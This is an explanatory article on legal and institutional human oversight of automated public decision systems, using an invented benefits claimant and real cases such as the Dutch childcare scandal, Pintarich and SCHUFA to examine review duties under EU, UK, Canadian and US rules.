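# Human authority and institutional review over automated governance systems

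## What does it mean for people to stay in charge of an automated system?

An automated governance system is software that makes, recommends or enforces decisions under public rules, or under private rules with comparable effect. Benefit agencies use such systems to calculate what a household receives, police forces use them to choose where to patrol, and video platforms use them to block uploads that may infringe copyright. The software can be simple. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, includes systems based on fixed rules and programmed logic as well as those that use machine learning.

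For people to stay in charge, someone must be able to correct a wrong decision before it causes harm, and someone must be able to change or stop a system that keeps making wrong decisions. Much of the difficulty arises because the law may give either power to a person or body that cannot use it in practice.

Some of these systems only advise. Predictive policing software ranks places or people by risk, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) found in *Algorithmic governance* that in most cases an officer still made the final decision on whether to act. Advice can reach many people. According to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, the UK benefits ministry profiled around one million people in one year with a model for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit.

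In other systems, the output is the decision and takes effect without anyone having to act. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities ran childcare benefits partly in this way, automatically approving every application that scored as low-risk. Such an approval is a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when a person understands the output, weighs other relevant information and can change the result.

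Enforcement systems carry out decisions. YouTube's ContentID compares uploads with a database of copyrighted works. When it finds a match, it blocks the upload, passes the upload's earnings to the rightsholder or leaves it up, depending on the rightsholder's choice. ContentID both makes the decision and enforces it. In a benefits office, these steps can be separate. An official decides that someone owes money, and a program deducts it from each later payment.

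The boundaries between these kinds shift in practice. Katzenbach and Ulbricht report that police officers have complained about lacking discretion over where to patrol. Software that is officially only advisory comes close to making the decision if its users cannot realistically reject its advice.

### One claim, from rule to appeal

An invented case helps show who holds power. Dana, a cleaner with two employers, renews her housing supplement, which the statute grants to anyone with a monthly income below €1,500.

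Long before Dana applies, a ministry team and a software contractor must settle what the statute left open, such as whether "monthly income" means wages earned in a month or wages received in it. They choose wages received, because payment dates are easy to check. At this stage, the legislature, the minister, the policy team and the programmers could all change the outcome for Dana and everyone else on the same pay cycle. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the decisive judgements are made this early, in the choice of objectives, data and weightings, so a reviewer at the end of the process deals with effects and never reaches the causes. His is an opinion piece about adaptive systems, illustrated mainly by a hypothetical city, but the argument also applies to a plain income rule. It is also not always clear how easily officials can revise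 a rule once it is in code. JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a British report on benefits administration, describes two court cases over Universal Credit in which the computer system's real constraints, and the scope for adapting it, remained unclear.

Dana then enters her rent and her employers' names, and the employers report her wages. One of them pays early because of a public holiday, so two payments land in the same month and her recorded income comes to €1,900. At this stage, Dana could change the outcome if she saw the figure and contested it. The employer could also change it by filing again, as could a clerk with permission to edit the record. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system detect this sort of conflict between declared and recorded income and pass the case to a person, but warns that software will do so only if somebody has built in the mechanism.

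A second program then scores the claim for risk of error or fraud, and the mismatch raises Dana's score. The people who chose the risk factors and set the cut-off could change the outcome, but her caseworker might not be able to. Big Brother Watch describes a British scoring model for housing and council tax benefit in which council officers could raise a claimant's score but not lower one that looked wrong.

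Claims with low scores go through without review. Dana's claim goes to a caseworker, whose screen shows the score, the income figure and two buttons. He can confirm the refusal or override it, which replaces the system's result with his own decision. If he phoned Dana, he would learn about the public holiday within a minute, but he has sixty other claims that day, so he confirms the refusal without calling.

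A letter goes out to Dana, and overnight a payment program mistakenly stops her supplement. A manager with access to the program could still suspend that decision. Otherwise the outcome depends on Dana, and her chances depend on the letter. She can spot the mistake if the letter gives the month and figure the decision was based on, but probably not if it says only that she does not meet the conditions.

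Dana asks for a reconsideration. A second official can reverse the refusal, and if that fails, a tribunal can. The judge may restore Dana's supplement, but the code will keep counting early wages the same way for everyone else until the ministry changes it. The officials who wrote the rule could have spared her all of this, but they had never heard of her. The caseworker was the first person who could hear her story.

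### Necessary links and outside correctors

The caseworker had to press a button before anything could happen to Dana's claim. The low-scoring claims didn't require this step, although a supervisor may have been watching them on a dashboard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases a classification on this difference. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and corrective if the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. The paper compares constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch.

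The quickest way to tell approval from veto is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If Dana's refusal needs the caseworker's approval and he is ill for a week, it has no effect until he returns and approves it. If he instead has three days to veto it, it takes effect on the fourth. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts approval and veto on neighbouring levels, which suggests that the machine gains only slightly more authority from one to the next. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two.

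Calling a person's role constitutive or corrective does not mean that the person oversees the system well. A required signature counts as constitutive even when it has become routine, so someone who clicks "approve" all day is necessary to the process but may oversee nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, a well-placed corrector can protect people better than someone who approves decisions with little scrutiny.

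People's ability to correct an automated decision depends on when they act. Only the supervisor can correct Dana's present claim, by stepping in before the decision takes effect. This can mean checking a day's batch the next morning, provided the office holds the results until then. An auditor who reads last month's logs can alter only future decisions. A policy team can also set limits in advance, such as a ban on automatic refusals where income records conflict, and revise them with experience.

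Baum and Laux define the arrangements but give no evidence on which catches more errors. Whether people are in charge also depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. For example, Dana could not be refused without her caseworker, but the caseworker has no part in producing the score.

Official documents tend to use looser terms, describing a person as "in", "on" or "over" the loop, and these terms have no settled meanings. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, uses "over" and "on" interchangeably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes them, and its person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The EU has also used "in command" for people who hold ultimate authority over a system. Even "in the loop" varies in meaning. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025)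 summarises the EU's 2019 usage as real-time feedback that guides or corrects outputs, which may be corrective involvement in Baum and Laux's sense.

| Label | What the person does | Type of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Takes or approves each decision | Constitutive |
| On the loop | Monitors a running system and can step in | Corrective, in real time |
| Over the loop, Singapore's usage | The same as "on the loop" | Corrective, in real time |
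| Over the loop, the other usage | Sets objectives and reviews overall results | Corrective, in advance or afterwards |
| Out of the loop | Has no means of overriding a decision | None |
| In command | Holds ultimate authority over the system | Depends on how the person uses that authority |

Leaving people "out of the loop" can be defensible. The PDPC gives the example of Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, where a poor match seldom hurts anyone. The reassuring term "human in the loop" is more of a problem. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize writers for using it to imply safety without examining what the human does, much as companies use green language to imply environmental virtue. The criticism is fair, since the phrase is of little use until the reader knows what the person sees, how long they have and what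 happens if they say nothing.

### Formal and effective authority

Dana's caseworker had formal authority, the legal power of an office or body to make or change a decision. It is less certain whether he had effective authority, the practical ability to make or change the decision with the time, information and permissions at hand. The distinction comes from the economics of the firm. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and traces that control to the structure of information. A director who may choose any supplier but knows nothing about suppliers will usually approve the one the purchasing clerk recommends.

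The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that reviewers can have formal authority over a case without the information they need to judge it. In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" that gave applications points on several dozen risk factors. One factor was citizenship, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens scored higher. Civil servants then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. They could label a parent a fraudster however small the error, and a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim all past benefits and end future ones. But Amnesty International reports that the civil servants could not see what information had produced the score, so they had to confirm or dispel a suspicion without knowing the reasons for it.

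The fraud label then led to further consequences without anyone checking. If a parent with the label had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities by default added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

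It is hard to say how much of this a better-informed reviewer would have prevented. Amnesty International, which campaigns against such systems and worked largely from official documents, also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud operation. An official who had seen the citizenship factor might have gone along with it, but would at least have had the chance to object.

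Besides information, people overseeing an automated system need the time, training and permission to override it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

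*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test, though it is about research rather than public administration. An approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the recommendation. It also notes that whoever selects the evidence and the alternatives can shape a decision without having the right to approve it, which fairly describes the program that filled the caseworker's screen. Even a reviewer who can do all this may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

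### Reviewing a case and reviewing a system

The caseworker could help Dana only through human review, in which a person examines a single automated result before or after it takes effect. In institutional review, a body such as a court, ombudsman, auditor, regulator or parliament examines a whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows both inside a hospital. A radiologist who thinks the software has misread a scan overrides that output. A governance committee that sees a pattern of misreadings restricts the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The committee reviews the whole system, but because it belongs to the hospital, it lacks the independence of a court or an outside auditor.

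Some faults are visible only when someone compares many cases. A Dutch official reading one file saw a high score but could not tell from it that foreign nationals scored higher. An auditor who sorted the refusals in Dana's scheme by pay date would find the holiday problem in an afternoon, whereas sixty caseworkers might each treat it as a single odd claim. Review of individual cases is still needed, because an audit that corrects the rule next year comes too late to help Dana pay this month's rent. Baum and Laux recommend layers of review because front-line staff who help run a process are badly placed to judge it, and an independent reviewer higher up can be more detached.

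Institutions can lack authority just as individuals can. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

### Three ways to lose control

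The most familiar failure is rubber-stamping, or approving automated results without really examining them. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites investigations that found many staff processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

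People can also lose control of an automated system when everyone in the responsible office does the job well. Suppose that a fraud unit in another ministry connects its matching software directly to the payment program, and Dana's supplement stops before the benefits office has looked at her claim. The benefits office is the competent authority, the public body that the law empowers to act on the matter. Stopping the payment without it is an institutional bypass, which means that an official effect occurs without the body or procedure that the law assigns to it. The lawful route would be a handoff, in which the fraud unit passes its finding to the benefits office, which decides what to do.

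Human control can also fail when the right body has the power to intervene and intends to use it, but acts too late. In 2016 and 2017, four Dutch advisory councils warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people into serious financial trouble. Parliament appointed its committee of investigation in July 2020, seven years after the tax authorities adopted the risk model.

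## Why should a person, and not a machine, hold the power to decide?

Dana's caseworker confirmed the refusal without looking into it, so Dana would have been no worse off that day if the program had decided alone. Anyone who wants a person to hold the power to decide has to explain what that person adds, including in offices where the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

Many governments have endorsed some right to have a person with final authority review important automated decisions. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. Legal scholars are more divided. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) tests four possible justifications for holding such a right against the government and concludes that none supports it in general. The Regulatory Review's *A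 Right to a Better Decision* still calls his analysis the most systematic on the question.

Arguments for giving a person the power to decide usually rest on legality, discretion, accountability or respect. People often treat these four arguments as one, although they require quite different things.

### The statute names an office

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and statutes usually give a power to a particular office. Under Australian tax law, for instance, the power to waive interest on late tax belongs to the Commissioner of Taxation. The Commissioner can pass that power on only as far as the law allows, normally to other officials. A computer program holds no office, so its output should have no legal force if nobody who holds the power has made the decision.

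The objection that officials have always used instruments applies only when someone adopts the result. An official who adopts a figure from a calculator has made the decision herself. But when a program issues refusals overnight and no one looks at them, the agency needs some other legal basis.

A legislature can give a machine legal authority to decide. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, for example, allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own. The principle of legality therefore does not rule out decisions by machine, but it requires lawmakers, rather than a ministry's IT department, to authorise them.

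A short clause about "computer programs" may still leave too much unsettled. Parliament could have authorised the software in Dana's case without anyone there knowing how the ministry and its contractor had defined "monthly income". If the argument from legality is sound, someone with the power to make or interpret the rules must also approve what the programmers have written.

### The Pintarich letter

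In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether anyone had made a decision. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The Commissioner had delegated the power to do so to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart handled the request in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

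After speaking to Pintarich, the officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter that the officer never read. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later called the letter a mistake and would waive only a small part of the interest.

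The officer testified that he had meant only to arrange payment of the tax while the request to waive the interest was pending. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so large a sum. Accountants Daily, a trade news site, quoted a statement that the system would not have let him change the letter's wording or interest figure.

Two of the three judges accepted Pintarich's reading of the letter but still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest required a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act expressing it, and nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest.

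Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the officer had the authority to decide, the request was before him, and anyone reading the letter would have taken it for a decision. Kerr compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with errors and signs it unread. He warned that agencies could otherwise disown their letters by pointing to what an official had been thinking. The High Court refused leave to appeal that October, according to a Tax Institute (2018) post whose author thought the legal niceties were of little practical help in running a modern tax system.

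The majority expected such situations to be rare and did not rule on full automation. Their test fits full automation badly, though, because a program goes through no mental process. Unless a statute gives the program's output legal force, a claimant might have no decision to appeal against, or the agency might be able to take back what the program granted. In this case, the requirement of human thought protected the tax office rather than the citizen. It would be better for the legislature to bind agencies to what their systems send out, with a procedure for correcting errors, than for courts to search for what an official had in mind.

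### Judgments that no one can fix in advance

The officer could have waived Pintarich's interest under a provision for "special circumstances" that make a waiver "fair and reasonable". Parliament did not list those circumstances, and nobody could foresee every good reason for paying late. When a law deliberately leaves a choice open, whoever decides must be able to consider facts that the drafters never thought of. A program can weigh only the kinds of facts that its designers or training data gave it. If it handles such cases alone, it replaces that discretion with a rule that parliament chose not to make.

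Defenders of automation reply that officials don't live up to this description either. They follow office guidelines and habits, and their results can vary widely. A 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one US Social Security office found that some granted fewer than 10% of disability claims, while others granted more than 90%. Differences between the claims may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

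Huq also uses the example of US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. By one estimate, disparities between judges then doubled, so that a defendant could serve six months longer because a harsh judge heard the case. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. A well-built system would at least give the same answer to two people with the same facts. Its owners could also test it for bias and adjust it, which is difficult to do with a judge.

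This is a serious argument against trusting officials simply because they are human, but a weaker one for automating discretion. A system can be consistent and still group the wrong people together, as Dana's program did with early wages. A model that learns from past decisions can respond to combinations of facts that no one wrote down, but it predicts how officials would have decided, and they may have been wrong. Even Huq would keep machines away from ethical or morally charged judgments, and from tasks with nothing suitable to predict. If officials' decisions vary intolerably, the legislature can openly narrow their discretion, which leaves less for a person to judge and allows more of the work to go safely to software.

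### How Germany, Finland and Sweden draw the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as enacted in 2016, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the act involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to revoke a licence. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether those conditions are met, and courts review such judgments only in part. Marking an exam is a standard example.

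The ban in section 35a covers fewer decisions than it seems to. German courts treat most vague statutory terms, such as the "reliability" of a trader, as having one right answer that a judge can fully review. These terms leave the authority no margin of assessment, so section 35a does not bar a machine from applying them, even though they may be hard to program.

As a safeguard, Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority that uses automatic means to take account of relevant facts that a party provides and that the automatic process would miss. Under the tax code, a taxpayer can provide such facts in a designated free-text field on the return, and filling it in gives the tax office a reason to pass the case to an official.

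Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, make a similar distinction but let the authority decide which cases qualify. An authority may automate a decision if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter calls for case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes models that derive their own rules from data. The authority must also tell the recipient that the decision was automated. The advance assessment is the weak point, because an agency with a backlog has an incentive to conclude that its cases are simple.

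Sweden is more permissive. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or the agency may make it automatically. The section contains no exception for decisions that involve discretion. Municipalities could not automate decisions at first because their own statute let boards delegate them only to people. Parliament extended automation to most municipal work in 2022.

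Swedish agencies must still be objective and investigate each case properly. A program that ignored a claimant's circumstances could therefore produce an unlawful decision, but somebody would have to notice and challenge it. The German and Finnish rules are meant to prevent such decisions from being automated. EU data-protection law adds separate rights to human intervention in all three countries.

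### A parking fine and a care assessment

Suppose a city charges a fixed €30 for parking without a ticket. A camera reads the number plate, a program checks for a payment, and if there is none, the city's system sends a demand for the €30. This looks like the ideal case for letting a machine decide, because the facts are simple, the sum is the same for everyone, and a mistaken charge is small and easy to refund.

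But a driver may have stopped because her passenger was having a heart attack, and whether to pursue her is a matter of judgment. German law recognises this by leaving the prosecution of regulatory offences to the authority's discretion, and it excludes these offences from the Administrative Procedure Act. A strict rule against automating discretionary decisions would therefore prevent a program from issuing even a parking fine. It is more sensible to let the program issue the demand and have a person consider any excuse the driver offers. She knows about the heart attack and can report it, so little harm is done if a person reviews the case only after the demand is issued.

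Suppose a city has to decide how much help an 84-year-old man needs at home. He can wash himself on good days. His daughter does the shopping but is exhausted, and he tells every visitor that he manages perfectly well. Someone has to notice that he doesn't and judge how much a family can reasonably be expected to do. A form is unlikely to capture this. He may also be the least likely person to contest the result, so a right to complain afterwards would protect him much less than having a person make the decision in the first place.

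Parts of the assessment can still be automated. In Germany's long-term care insurance, an assessor rates people in six areas of life, such as mobility and self-care. Arithmetic then converts the weighted total into one of five care grades. Finland's rule allows this kind of division, since a program may complete a decision once an official has assessed the parts that need judgment. Australia has gone further in aged care, where an algorithm classifies how much support older people need.

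Drawing the line at discretion therefore works better for the steps of a decision than for whole categories of decisions. It also does not account for what is at stake, since Dana can lose her home under an income rule that involves no discretion.

### Someone must answer for the decision

When an official wrongs somebody, her superior can demand an explanation and discipline her, and a minister may have to defend the department in parliament. Nobody can hold a program to account in this way. The argument is that if a program decides, no one answers for the result, so a person must decide each case.

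The last step does not follow, because someone can answer for a decision without having made it personally, as a minister does for the work of thousands of officials. Automation also involves human choices. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI system in civic use as public policy codified in a computational tool and embedded in an institution. On that definition, the people to question are those who adopted the policy.

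Automation can even strengthen their control. A minister's instruction may reach a local office late or garbled, whereas a change in the code applies to every case as soon as it goes live. Requiring a person to sign each decision can also misplace blame. If Dana complained, her caseworker would have to explain an income rule that he did not write and could not change.

The remaining worry is that a ministry, a contractor and a data supplier can each blame the others, so the law has to specify which office is responsible for the system. Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had questioned how that could work when no civil servant acts. Under the 2023 reforms, an authority must take a formal decision before it puts an automated process into use. That gives investigators an official act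 to examine and officials to question about it.

Good results do not remove the need for someone to be accountable for the decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people ask whether the output was accurate, but also who had the right to set the rules, whether they can follow the reasons and whether they can have the decision reviewed. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. Even a better tool might not have satisfied the residents who objected.

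Abiri addresses whether people accept power, not whether they should. His remedies, which include published principles, short letters giving reasons in plain language and a reliable channel for challenges, also leave room for automation. He notes that Coglianese and Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), had already outlined conditions under which machine-learning decisions could be compatible with giving reasons and with review. Defenders of automation often compare a machine-learning system to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm must show that her thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain its physics. The comparison holds for measurement but helps less when the dispute is over which temperature the law should have required.

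### A hearing from someone who can understand

The argument from respect is that people can give reasons, and when the state is about to impose a burden on a person, it owes her a chance to give hers to someone who can understand them. Software can record her answers, but it does not understand what losing a home would mean, so a person should hear her.

Huq discusses a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil first described. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into the result. Huq warns against designing a system around this persuasive story, because he cares about the total number of wrongful decisions, and human review may add errors as well as remove them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*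 gives a hypothetical example in which wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If sympathetic reviewers raise the grades, the results become less accurate and less fair.

Huq also doubts that people are better than machines at showing respect. A rushed official may be contemptuous, and a claimant may find it less humiliating to submit her finances to a machine than to a powerful stranger. The law doesn't guarantee everyone a personal hearing either. A legislature can change a million people's benefits without hearing any of them individually. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. This right would cover due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce it in court.

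Parts of this are convincing. An official who barely looks up from the screen shows nobody any respect, and an office shouldn't make serious mistakes for the sake of a personal touch. But even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes, and its average accuracy doesn't help someone like Taylor, who has the one fact that would correct the mistake in her case. The comparison with legislation fails because a general law rests on facts about a population, while Taylor was refused because of a supposed fact about her. The risk of uneven appeals is real, but it can be reduced by helping poorer claimants to appeal and by checking reviewers' decisions for patterns.

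Another option is to let software decide and have officials provide the empathy. With less paperwork, staff would have more time to listen to people and explain what happened. This would improve many benefits offices, and people tend to accept decisions more readily when they feel heard. But it does not meet the demand on its own, because a claimant's reasons make no difference if the listener cannot change the outcome or take the case to someone who can.

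Respecting people does not require a person at every step. An applicant who gets everything she asked for does not need a hearing. Most others only need to be able to reach someone who can change the result before serious harm occurs. But someone who is unlikely to complain, such as a man who says he manages perfectly well, needs a person to come to him.

### What the arguments require

Only the argument from discretion requires a person to decide every case, and only where the law leaves a real choice about the individual. The argument from respect requires a person when somebody contests an adverse decision, or when a decision with grave effects depends on circumstances that the system cannot register. The arguments from legality and accountability require lawful authority for the system and a named office that approves its rules and answers for its results, which can be provided without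 a person deciding individual cases.

Applying the income limit in Dana's case takes no discretion, so a program could properly do it. The ministry would have to adopt the definition of income as its own and take responsibility for it. Dana would also need a chance, before the payments stopped, to explain about the public holiday to someone who could reverse the refusal.

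## When does the law require a person, and what must that person be able to do?

Whether the law gives Dana a human reviewer depends partly on the trigger, the fact that obliges an office to involve a person, and partly on the standard, what that person must know and do for their involvement to count. If a law had a trigger but no standard, a reviewer could approve automated decisions without examining them.

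### What triggers human review

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, whether a person is required depends mainly on how seriously a decision affects someone. Canada's federal government rates a whole system before using it, and the rating determines whether a person must make the decision. In Colorado, a new Act will let people request a review after an adverse outcome. The laws also apply to different bodies, so the same software may need a human reviewer in a ministry but not in a bank.

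| Trigger | Law | What the organisation must do | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant effect on the person | EU: GDPR Article 22 | Involve a person in the decision, unless an exception applies | Public bodies and businesses |
| Significant effect on the person | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Offer safeguards if nobody took a meaningful part in the decision | Public bodies and businesses |
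| Significant effect on the person | California: privacy regulations | Give notice and usually an opt-out if nobody took a real part | Businesses above set size or data thresholds |
| Impact level | Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Have a person make the final decision at levels III and IV | Federal departments |
| Impact level | US: memorandum M-25-21 | Oversee "high-impact" uses and offer timely human review | Federal agencies |
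| Impact level | EU: AI Act Article 14 | Design and staff "high-risk" systems for human oversight | Public bodies and businesses |
| Adverse outcome | Colorado: SB 26-189 | Explain the outcome within 30 days | Businesses |
| Request by the person affected | Colorado; also the EU and UK after many solely automated decisions | Have a person look at the decision again | As above for each law |

Dana's claim is with a ministry, so California's rules would not help her, and Colorado's Act probably wouldn't either. Colorado's Department of Law wrote in October 2026 that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), although the Act lists public benefits among the fields it covers. A private company that decides benefit claims for a government may still have to comply, because the Act's duties apply to anyone doing business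 in Colorado who uses a system it covers.

### The EU's ban, and a score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application is the usual example of a similarly significant one. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

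An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies usually need a law, because people who depend on the money can hardly consent freely. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police forces.

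Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot escape the ban merely by adding a person at the end of the process. The guidelines warn against "fabricating human involvement" and require more than a "token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes both phrases.

Another way to escape the requirement is to have one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a poor score to a loan applicant, who was then turned down. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its business partners made the decisions.

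The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could claim that it had made no decision.

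The ruling puts the duties on the organisation that knows how the score was produced. It concerned contracts, but the reasoning also fits a fraud unit whose scores a benefits office nearly always follows. It remains unclear how heavily a decision must rely on a score to meet the court's standard of "strongly", since the court set no percentage. Counting how often staff depart from a score is an obvious test but not conclusive, because staff who agree with it 98% of the time may be rubber-stamping it or may be checking a score that is usually right.

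### The UK allows first and reviews afterwards

The UK has kept the category of solely automated decisions but dropped most of the ban on them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026).

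Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could accept a less thorough review than the regulator would.

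A British ministry can therefore refuse a claim automatically and offer the claimant a review by a person later, provided that it has a lawful basis for using the data and the stricter rule does not apply. This may work for someone who reads the letter and replies, but the 84-year-old who needs care would probably never ask for a review.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March, gives the fullest account of meaningful involvement under the new Articles. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still be changed, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

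The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. This would rule out a common defence of automated offices, that people made the decisions because they wrote the rules.

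But the draft's definition of a "decision" still partly allows that defence. The ICO excludes cases in which software only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A ministry could argue that the program in Dana's case only applied the income limit, although the ICO also lists the refusal of a benefit as a decision with legal effect. Dana would need the safeguards just as much if the ministry's argument succeeded, because the mistake was in how the program counted her wages.

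The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). In June, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the update as under consultation. The regulator planned to withdraw its older guidance only after finalising the new text, so at that point the statute was binding but the new guidance on how to interpret it was still provisional.

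### Rules that governments set for their own systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment, which assigns the system a level from I, for brief and reversible effects, to IV, for very serious effects that cannot be undone. The system can decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

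This lets a department know before launch whether it needs decision-makers, so it can hire and train them. But the level is assigned to the system as a whole, so it can understate the harm to some individuals. A two-week delay is moderate and reversible for most claimants, but a claimant with no savings could lose her home over it. The requirement also specifies who makes the final decision, but not how long they must spend on it.

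In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to government services. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the rules by having someone sign the output.

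Under M-25-21, agencies must train the people who operate such systems, arrange suitable human oversight, and give those affected timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The older memorandum also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human alternative, but M-25-21 does not. Both memoranda are instructions to agencies, so a claimant cannot sue for breach of either one.

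### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation using it must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

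The people overseeing the system must understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

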